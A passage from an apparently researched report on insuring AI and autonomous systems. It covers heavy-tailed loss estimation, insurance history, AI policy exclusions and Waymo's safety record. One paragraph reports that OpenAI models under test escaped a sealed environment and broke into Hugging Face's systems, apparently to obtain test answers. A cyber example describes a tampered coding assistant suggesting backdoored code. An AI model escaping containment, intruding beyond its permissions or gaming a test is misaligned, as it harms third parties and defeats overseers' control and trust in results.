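Average success also fell on two other collections of tasks, from 64% to 38% and from 56% to 40%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 percentage points worse on the altered ones. An insurer that set its price from the original tasks would have charged about the same to cover either model.

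When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the difficulty came from discovering the change and working out what it meant. Noticing it was often the easier part. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected a change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

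Singh and colleagues selected changes that broke a working solution, so these figures are not an estimate of how often real changes will make an agent fail. They also did not test the models with the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores, which may adapt better.

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of original and altered tasks. It succeeded on 29.5% of altered tasks it had not seen, compared with 11.1% after the same amount of training on unaltered tasks alone, and it did no worse on the originals. Lehman and colleagues call this approach "anticipate-and-train" and doubt that it can prepare a system for kinds of change its designers did not think of. On altered tasks from a second collection, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%, though all seven larger models had also done worse on that collection.

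## What insurers do when they cannot estimate a loss

Insurers have to learn from disasters that have already happened, whereas researchers can rerun a test of a learning system as often as they like. When losses have a heavy tail, any estimate of the average depends largely on a handful of the largest losses.

### Measuring the tail

The usual way to estimate a tail index is the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest losses on record. If X₁ is the largest of these and X_k the smallest, the estimate is

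α = k / Σ ln(X_j/X_k), summed over j from 1 to k.

For Pareto losses with tail index α, the natural logarithm of the ratio between a large loss and the threshold it exceeds averages 1/α. An insurer can therefore estimate α by dividing the number of large losses by the sum of their logarithms. If the biggest losses are many times the threshold, the sum is large and the estimate is low. Suppose the threshold is £1 million and an insurer's five largest claims are £16 million, £8 million, £4 million, £2 million and £1 million. The logarithms add up to 6.93, and 5/6.93 gives a tail index of 0.72, which would make the expected loss infinite because it is below 1.

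Someone has to choose k, the number of largest losses used in the estimate. If k is small, the estimate depends on a few claims, and if it is large, the estimate includes ordinary losses that may not follow the pattern of the tail. Chen and Wang give a rough rule of using the top 1% to 5% of records and checking that the estimate stays steady as k changes. The estimate settles at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but it never settles for one set of data on AT&T's shares.

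They also collect estimates from other researchers.

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Some windstorm catastrophes | about 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Marine losses at a French insurer | about 0.9 |
| Fire losses from a Belgian reinsurance broker | about 1 |

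The earthquake range comes from seismic theory, not from a list of claims. The banking range comes from Marco Moscadelli's 2004 study of eight lines of business. His estimate was below 1 in six, but significantly below 1 in only two. Switzerland's financial regulator is more optimistic. Its standard solvency test uses default values between 1 and 2 for most major damage insurance.

If the low estimates are right, cyber losses and nuclear accidents have an infinite expected cost, and pooling them can increase the danger to each member. But no finite record can establish that the expected cost is infinite. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly α/√k, where α is the tail index and k is the number of large losses, so the true index behind the five claims could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.35. The mean is finite only if the index is above 1. With 100 large losses and an estimate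 of 0.95, the range is 0.76 to 1.14, which includes both possibilities. Telling 0.95 apart from 1 would take about 1,400 large losses, or 28,000 records if the large ones are the top 5%.

The mean also depends on losses larger than any yet seen, and more precision would not change that. Suppose an insurer has recorded 500 losses of at least £1 million, drawn from a distribution with a tail index of 0.7. The mean would be infinite unless something made losses above £100 billion impossible. But even without such a limit, there is an 85% chance that all 500 losses would be below £100 billion, so the insurer usually could not tell from its record whether the limit exists.

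### Nuclear reactors

In the 1950s, American utilities wanted liability insurance before they would build nuclear power stations, but there was no record of commercial reactor accidents. In March 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident they considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Experts willing to estimate the probability of a major release gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

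Those figures imply expected property damage of between $7 and $70,000 a year for each reactor. A utility could easily have paid a premium based on the higher figure, but one accident could cost far more than insurers were able to pay. They formed pools that together offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, less than 1% of the worst-case loss.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act later that year, adding $500 million of government cover and limiting the total liability for an accident to $560 million. Victims of the $7 billion accident would have recovered about eight cents for each dollar of damaged property. Private insurers did sell the first $60 million of cover, so Allen (2026) goes too far in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, by writing that they would not cover nuclear power at any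 price the utilities could pay.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer of nuclear accident coverage with industry money. Private insurers now provide $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator must contribute, which would bring the total available to about $16 billion. The most serious accident at an American commercial plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. Because the insurers did not know the loss rate, they had already arranged to keep much of each premium in reserve for ten years and then refund whatever was not spent on claims.

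### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial property policies and did not charge for it separately. The attacks of 11 September cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, paid most of this and excluded terrorism from most contracts when they came up for renewal. Insurers then excluded it from their own policies, with the approval of regulators in most states.

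Some cover remained available at a much higher price. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, about 276 times as much per dollar of cover. If the new price covered only expected losses, it would imply a total loss every 22 years. Probably no underwriter believed that. Capital was scarce, and the few insurers still selling had little competition.

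The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to paying part of very large losses. Under the current terms, an insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, then 20% of any loss above that. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $5 billion loss would pay $200 million plus 20% of the remaining $4.8 billion, or $1.16 billion. Total payments under the programme stop at $100 billion a year.

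Terrorism cover then returned quickly. The insurance broker Marsh found that 27% of its large American clients bought it in 2003 and 58% in 2005. Nobody knew much more by then about how often large attacks would happen, but insurers knew that the government would share the cost of one.

The recovery was only partly private, since the government charges nothing in advance for its share. Allen cites an industry group that regards the Act as a subsidy in practice and sees evidence of moral hazard. Britain had a similar experience a decade earlier, when reinsurers stopped covering terrorism after IRA bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993. The government helped set up a mutual pool, Pool Re, to keep central London insurable.

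### A maximum loss without a probability

An insurer can also limit its exposure without government help by changing the contract. In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re published a worked example about cyber insurance. An imaginary insurer collects $150 million a year from 10,000 policies, each with a $15,000 premium and a $2 million limit. About 2% of its customers suffer an ordinary incident each year, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer can estimate the expected cost of these incidents, $50 million a year, from its own records.

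Suppose programmers at 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker tampers with its model so that it recommends code with a hidden way in. No insurer's loss records contain anything like this. Gen Re gives no probability for it, but it could cost the insurer at most 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums.

The insurer can add a sub-limit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. If it pays each customer at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software source, the same attack costs it at most 4,000 × $100,000 = $400 million. Adding the ordinary $50 million brings the total to $450 million, or 300% of the year's premiums. Gen Re chose 300% because many cyber reinsurers pay a fixed share of an insurer's losses only up to about that level.

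| Event | Policies affected | Maximum per policy | Maximum cost | Share of yearly premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant, no sub-limit | 4,000 | $2 million | $8 billion | 5,333% |
| Coding assistant, with sub-limit | 4,000 | $100,000 | $400 million | 267% |
| Unknown shared source, with sub-limit | 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 billion | 667% |

The last row matters because the insurer may not know every product its customers share. The $400 million maximum holds only if the insurer has an accurate record of which customers use which products. Because the $1 billion maximum depends only on the number of policies, it holds even for an attack through software missing from that record.

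None of these figures includes a probability, but the insurer still needs some view of it to judge whether its premium is high enough. After paying ordinary claims, and ignoring expenses, it has $100 million left. That covers the expected cost of the attack only if the yearly probability is below 1.25% without the sub-limit, or up to 25% with it. An underwriter who could not defend an estimate of 1% might still be confident that the probability is below 25%.

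The customers bear whatever the insurer does not cover. If the attack costs each of them $2 million, they recover $400 million in total and lose the other $7.6 billion. The probability of an attack is still unknown, and the customers are less able than the insurer to spread the cost. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* (2026), an opinion piece, recommends managing the size of outcomes rather than relying on their probability. A sub-limit does this for the insurer but doesn't reduce the total loss.

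The most an insurer can lose also depends on how courts interpret the policy's wording. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya, which several governments attributed to Russia, spread around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. New Jersey courts disagreed, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court heard the case.

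Lloyd's now tries to settle such questions in advance. Gen Re reports that Lloyd's requires standalone cyber-attack policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, in addition to any war exclusion, and to include a robust basis for deciding whether a state was responsible. The exclusion removes the largest cyber losses from the contract, but it leaves customers with a new uncertainty, because investigators may take months to identify an attacker or may never identify one.

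### Taking AI out of existing policies

Many insurers now cover AI as they covered terrorism before 2001, without mentioning it or charging for it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several existing kinds of liability policy already provide such "silent" cover. If a company's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, a general policy that doesn't mention AI may well apply. Allen cites a July 2026 industry report which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced in this way.

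Since 2025 insurers have been preparing to remove coverage for generative AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for American insurers, produced three optional exclusions for it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives ISO's parent company's description of these exclusions.

| Form | What it excludes when the loss arises from generative AI |
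|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers wrote their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's version bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

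A filing allows an insurer to apply an exclusion, but some insurers may never do so. AIG says it has no current plans to. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that nobody yet knows how widely insurers will apply the exclusions or in which lines of insurance.

Allen explains the retreat with an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which scored generative AI against a nine-item version of Berliner's criteria for insurability. AI failed three outright, including those on maximum possible loss and on how much more the customer knows than the insurer, and raised significant problems on five more. Allen also lists AI losses and claims of very different sizes: 812 Canadian dollars for an airline's chatbot error, $25 million for a deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic.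 He concludes that any premium is a guess when the average loss is so unstable.

These examples involve four different kinds of harm, but that variety doesn't establish that the average is unstable. Fires also range from a scorched kitchen to a destroyed refinery, and fire insurers cope by sorting buildings into classes with separate records. AI insurers lack an accepted set of classes and enough claims in each. Allen recommends a shared database of AI incidents to supply both, modelled on the one to which American pilots report near misses.

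Brokers, who arrange insurance for customers, object to broad exclusions. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described AI claims so far as very limited. His colleague Nick Studer said that AI is often just a new form of an old risk and that nobody will be able to separate its contribution from the other causes of a loss. If an employee sends a payment to a fraudster after reading an AI-written email and ignoring two warnings, it is hard to say whether the loss arises from AI. Marsh earns money by placing cover, but the objection is sound. With an exclusion, the insurer no longer has to estimate how likely AI losses are, but a court may have to decide whether AI caused a particular loss.

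Studer was not certain that there are AI risks the insurance market has never considered, though Marsh is open to the possibility. A case from July 2026 comes close to being one. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Allen, whether a cyber policy covers such an intrusion may depend on how the policy defines a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors would exclude an AI agent.

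Eleven days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. An exclusion can remove cover for a whole class of events without listing them, so the drafters did not need to foresee that break-in. A broad exclusion protects an insurer against unforeseen outcomes, but it also removes cover for ordinary ones.

Experts disagree about how long the gap will last. Abraham and Sharkey predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect dedicated AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which started very small and reached $16.6 billion a year in the United States. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2026) argues that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave organisations exposed to serious harms from AI, while insurers carry potentially catastrophic risks they have not priced. Both views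 could be right, because cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature.

### Insurers that sell AI cover

Several companies already sell policies that name AI explicitly. Allen gives these examples.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed target | Insurer evaluates the system |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
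| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; customer must meet a safety standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, misuse of others' content and violations of EU AI rules | Only for a company's own generative models |

Munich Re has sold its cover since 2018, and the design shows how an insurer can set a price. Suppose a lender's screening tool misclassifies 4% of a random sample of 10,000 past applications, and the policy pays if the error rate exceeds 5% next year. The standard error of the 4% estimate is about 0.2 percentage points. If next year's applications resemble the sample, a payment is very unlikely, and the insurer can calculate its probability from the count of past errors, which makes it what Knight called a statistical probability.

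The calculation fails if conditions change, as they did in the experiments that altered computer tasks without warning. AIUC partly addresses this by having outside testers retest its customers' systems every quarter. This can reveal a decline in performance before it leads to many claims, but only on the kinds of task the testers try.

The limits protect the insurer on each policy but not against many policies paying out at once. If 100 companies with $50 million policies relied on one model, a single flaw could produce $5 billion of claims. This may be why AI developers have so little cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive can organise the parent's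 reserves, but it transfers risk to others only if it buys reinsurance.

Developers also limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap it at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI protects customers against intellectual property claims, but the business using the model bears most other losses, as it does under a sub-limit.

### Writing the disaster first

Limits work without an estimate of the loss, but an estimate would still help a government decide whether to provide a backstop for AI, or a developer decide how much to spend on safety. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate losses from catastrophes that have never happened. It divides events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. It aims to move events out of the last group by systematically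 imagining them.

The method works in rounds. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what, where and in what order. A separate group of underwriters reads it and estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to the estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the new total, and commissions another scenario. The total is

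expected yearly loss = Σ λ_k × ξ_k, summed over observed and imagined events,

where λ_k is the yearly frequency of event k and ξ_k its average cost.

The model for this is an exercise the US Treasury runs under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning and scatters radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. Insurers must work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Because the scenario is so specific, they can look up which of their policies fall inside the affected area.

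Suppose the method produces the following estimates for AI, with figures invented for illustration.

| Event | Yearly frequency | Average cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud wave, already observed | 0.1 | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Power grid failure, imagined | 0.01 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Engineered disease, imagined | 0.001 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $1.7 billion a year, but an analyst who counted only past events would estimate $0.2 billion. Carpenter and colleagues prove more generally that if an analyst who does not speculate notices an imagined event with probability π, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. Here λ × ξ is $1.5 billion, so with π = 0.2 the average shortfall would be $1.2 billion.

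The proof uses the underwriters' estimates as the standard of comparison and assumes that their errors about cost average out to zero. That assumption is in doubt for events that have never happened. If the underwriters put the frequency of the engineered disease at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the total rises to $10.7 billion, and at 0.0001 it falls to $0.8 billion. The Treasury exercise doesn't help them choose a frequency, because insurers mainly report how much the bomb would cost them, not how likely it is. The method's cost estimates are therefore better tested than its frequency estimates.

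Carpenter and colleagues answer the worry that vivid stories will frighten people into absurd estimates. The underwriters assign the probabilities, not the writers, and they are free to decide that a terrifying scenario is almost impossible. A detailed account also gives them more to check. They can ask whether a terrorist could get into the laboratory, or whether a power company would notice the fault, and each doubtful step is a reason to lower the estimated frequency. The account may also suggest a cheap way to prevent the disaster, which would be useful whatever the probability.

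The method also requires each event to have a finite average cost. If cyber losses have a tail index of 0.6 or 0.7, neither the average cost nor the expected total would be finite. An insurer with a policy limit could still use the method for its own payments, because the limit caps them, but a government that expects to bear all losses above the limit could not use it for its share.

The total omits events that nobody imagines, however many rounds the agency completes. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that after long speculation analysts may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they have missed. They also warn that an AI system trying to cause harm might read the published scenarios and choose a different one, so the agency might have to keep some secret. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it adds new scenarios. That is plausible for prevention,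 but it holds for the estimate only if the frequencies assigned to those scenarios are roughly right.

### Why cover disappears

A withdrawal of cover does not prove that a risk has no usable probability, though some insurers do give that reason. Allen quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market and found that most of their answers about AI rested on opinion, not data. The surveys of underwriters also found that they charge more when a probability is unclear.

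Insurers may also withdraw when they know the probabilities. An insurer that knew exactly how likely a weak dam was to burst would still need enormous reserves to cover every house below it. Moral hazard can also lead insurers to withdraw, because they cannot easily see how carefully a customer supervises its AI systems. Legal doubt can have the same effect. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) describes a growing number and variety of AI lawsuits that raise complicated questions about who is responsible. An insurer might know exactly how often a chatbot gives bad advice and still not know whether its customer, the developer or nobody will have to pay.

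Policy limits help to separate these explanations. An insurer that follows the maxmin rule and thinks the chance of a loss could be as high as 20% must charge at least 20 cents per dollar of cover, whether the policy pays $25 million or $2.5 billion. If ignorance of the probability were the only obstacle, a lower limit would not reduce the price per dollar of cover. Yet insurers sell AI policies with limits of $25 million to $50 million and refuse much larger ones, which suggests that scarce capital and correlated losses restrict what they offer. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon gave the same explanation to the Financial Times, saying that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

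The history of terrorism cover supports this reading. Buyers returned after the government limited insurers' losses, although nobody had measured the frequency of attacks. Nuclear insurers sold $60 million of cover when expert estimates of the probability of an accident differed by a factor of 10,000. Lloyd's underwriters would insure a coronation against postponement, but Lloyd's now excludes state-backed cyber-attacks. Neither event has a useful record of past frequency. A postponement costs a known sum and does not affect other policies, while one cyber-attack could produce claims on thousands of them.

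## What driverless cars show about unforeseen situations

Driverless cars are the best-documented learned systems in an open environment, because American operators must report their crashes to a federal regulator. They have also produced evidence on a prediction from January 2025, when Lehman and colleagues wrote that moving a driving policy trained only in the United States to the United Kingdom, without further training, "currently seems exceedingly ambitious". Human drivers regularly make the same switch, though uncomfortably.

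### A British system abroad

The London company Wayve first trained its driving software in Britain. UKTN's *Wayve’s AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* reported in March 2025 that after 500 hours of American driving data, the software performed as well in the United States as in its British tests. A person who drives for an hour a day takes about 16 months to drive that many hours.

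Wayve then had a single model drive in 90 cities for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, on roads that included Alpine hairpins and the backstreets of Yokohama (Wayve, *Driving the World, Sight Unseen*, 2025). By the end of 2025, the model had driven in over 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan without being tuned for any of them. According to Wayve (2026), the company had no earlier local data for 219 of those cities.

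These results don't test the prediction as Lehman and colleagues worded it. The training data came from more than 70 countries, and Wayve's own fleets had collected some of it in London and California, so it included traffic on both sides of the road. A city without local data was probably a new example of a familiar kind of road system. But the results make the prediction less important in practice, because a developer who can collect 500 hours of local driving data has little reason to do without it. Changes that nobody can sample in advance are harder to handle.

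The tour is also limited evidence of safety because the supervisor could correct a mistake before it caused a crash. Wayve's announcement gives no figure for how often that happened, and an insurer would need one to price cover for the same car without a supervisor.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

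| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | 95% confidence interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |

Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and about 80 and 183 crashes in the other two categories. The intervals are calculated from those counts. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's rate for these crashes is about 85% below the human rate.

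Insurance claims add some information about fault, because a liability insurer generally pays only when its customer is to blame. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo have twice compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers, over 3.8 million miles and then over 25.3 million. In the first study, Waymo had no bodily injury claims, against a human rate of 1.11 per million miles, and its rate of property damage claims was 76% lower.

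| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.29) |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.68) |

Little of the difference in claims comes from Waymo's cars being newer than most. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims and 86% fewer property damage claims.

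The crash comparison covers only surface streets in five areas with almost no snow, and its human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, and state regulators barred Waymo from California's freeways on 17 November 2026 after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Within those limits, an insurer can price ordinary crashes from the record. Such crashes now have what Knight called a statistical probability, even though they happen on streets full of things the designers did not list.

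### How many miles a rare event requires

A record with no events at all still gives an upper limit on their rate. If an event has probability p on each mile, independently, the probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3, and it is lower still if the rate p is higher than 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p, which they call the rule of three.

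With no bodily injury claims in 3.8 million miles, the upper bound on the claim rate is 3/3.8 = 0.79 per million miles, below the human rate of 1.11. Waymo has also had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its areas.

| Area | Miles driven | Upper bound, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
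| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer of these crashes than human drivers are. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles, but that is too few miles to rule out a crash rate higher than the human one.

Comparing death rates takes far more driving. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, and showing a tenfold improvement would take 3 billion miles without a death. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) recommends a similar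 rule, testing for three to ten times the expected distance between serious accidents. The upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

The bound applies only if future miles resemble past ones, and software updates alone can break that condition. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that repairing one fault may introduce another. A company relying on road testing alone would therefore have to restart its count of miles after every repair. Waymo's figures are an average over many past versions of its software, and they provide no evidence about driving in snow.

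Miles can also be the wrong unit. Suppose a fleet drives 60 million miles in a city over three years without an earthquake. The rule gives a very low upper bound on crashes per mile, but for earthquakes n is 3 years, so the upper bound is one earthquake a year. The fleet's record contains no evidence about how its cars would behave in an earthquake, just as the insurer in the earlier example had observed only one dam.

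### Koopman's argument about rare situations

Koopman argues that developers cannot make a car safe just by test-driving it and fixing whatever goes wrong. His example is a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. A billion miles of testing would produce about 1,000 surprises, but the value of fixing them depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
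|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds met in a billion miles | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100,000 kinds of unforeseen situation, the developer fixes about a thousand problems and the car becomes only 1% safer. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that much of the total risk comes from situations that are individually very rare. Insurers usually use the term to mean that much of the cost comes from a few enormous losses.

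Good's method for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind could show which column is closer to the truth. With 100 kinds, almost every kind of surprise in the test would have occurred several times, so the next surprise would probably be familiar. With 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the surprises would have been the only one of their kind, and the next would almost certainly be new. Applying the method would require an operator's full log of incidents, and the answer would depend on how finely somebody sorted the incidents into kinds.

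The crash record counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument. Waymo's cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in their first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, according to an example on its website. The later total implies about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark barely changed over that period, so easier roads probably do not explain the fall. Either these crashes come from a manageable number of causes, or Waymo's improvements also help in situations its engineers have not seen. Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but a learned system may generalise from a fix to other situations.

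The argument is stronger for incidents that rarely injure anyone. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars repeatedly meeting situations they had no prepared response to as the company expanded to 15 American cities. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

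Some fixes also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. School buses are common, but he now defines an edge case as anything the training data underrepresent, no matter how often it appears on the road. This definition makes the argument harder to test, because almost any mistake by a car in working order counts as an edge case.

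Koopman accepts that nobody needs to catch every rare situation, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. He thinks reaching that point will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, companies rely on remote assistants, people who answer queries from the cars. These assistants also make mistakes, and Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, attributes a January 2026 incident in Austin to one of them. The car had sent a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, and it then passed the stopped bus illegally. Three human drivers had also passed the bus.

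### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks failed too.

Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. The cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some in the middle of junctions.

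The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that the company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each, a number it at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. Some cars stopped more than once, so the county transportation authority (SFCTA) seems to have counted stoppages rather than cars when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

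People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo let trips in progress continue at first, then suspended the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

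Remote assistance works like an insurance pool. A small staff can serve a large fleet because few cars normally need help at once. Suppose each of 800 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. That makes about 13 hours of work every hour, which 70 assistants can easily handle. If a power cut makes every car ask six questions an hour, the work rises to 80 hours, 10 more than the assistants can do, so the backlog grows by 600 questions every hour even though the assistants answer as quickly as before and the cars drive no worse. Fortune (2025) reported Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the software in the cars.

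The power cut was therefore not unforeseen in the strict sense. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and Koopman, Kane and Black had warned in 2019 that extreme weather, holidays and coordinated attacks could affect many cars in a fleet at once. But Waymo had not prepared for so many cars needing help at the same time. It could not have found this weakness in its crash statistics, which also leave out cars that block an ambulance without touching anything.

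Waymo has since changed the system so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. The company's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that cars that receive the message can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights without asking for help (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave hotline staff more training and began sorting operational problems by urgency. It declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has for each remote assistant, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

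Waymo took a more general precaution before a storm on 18 November 2026, reducing its fleet in response to the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Cars still got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic, and the company paused the service at about 11 a.m. Running fewer cars limits how many can fail together, much as a sub-limit caps an insurer's losses, and requires no estimate of how often they will fail. But Waymo could do this only because the storm was forecast, and the substation fire came without warning.

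## Designs for systems that must act without a reliable distribution

Waymo changed its system only after a real power cut showed that its remote assistants could not keep up. Some agents will need to behave acceptably the first time they meet something new, and researchers have proposed several designs for them. These designs differ in how they would handle the following case. An owner tells a household robot to clear the kitchen counter, where there is a humming metal box, plugged into the wall, unlike anything in the robot's training. The quickest way to finish is to unplug the box and put it in a cupboard. But the box is a cooler belonging to a visiting relative, and the medicine inside will spoil if the power is off for more than an hour.

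### More data and more hypotheses

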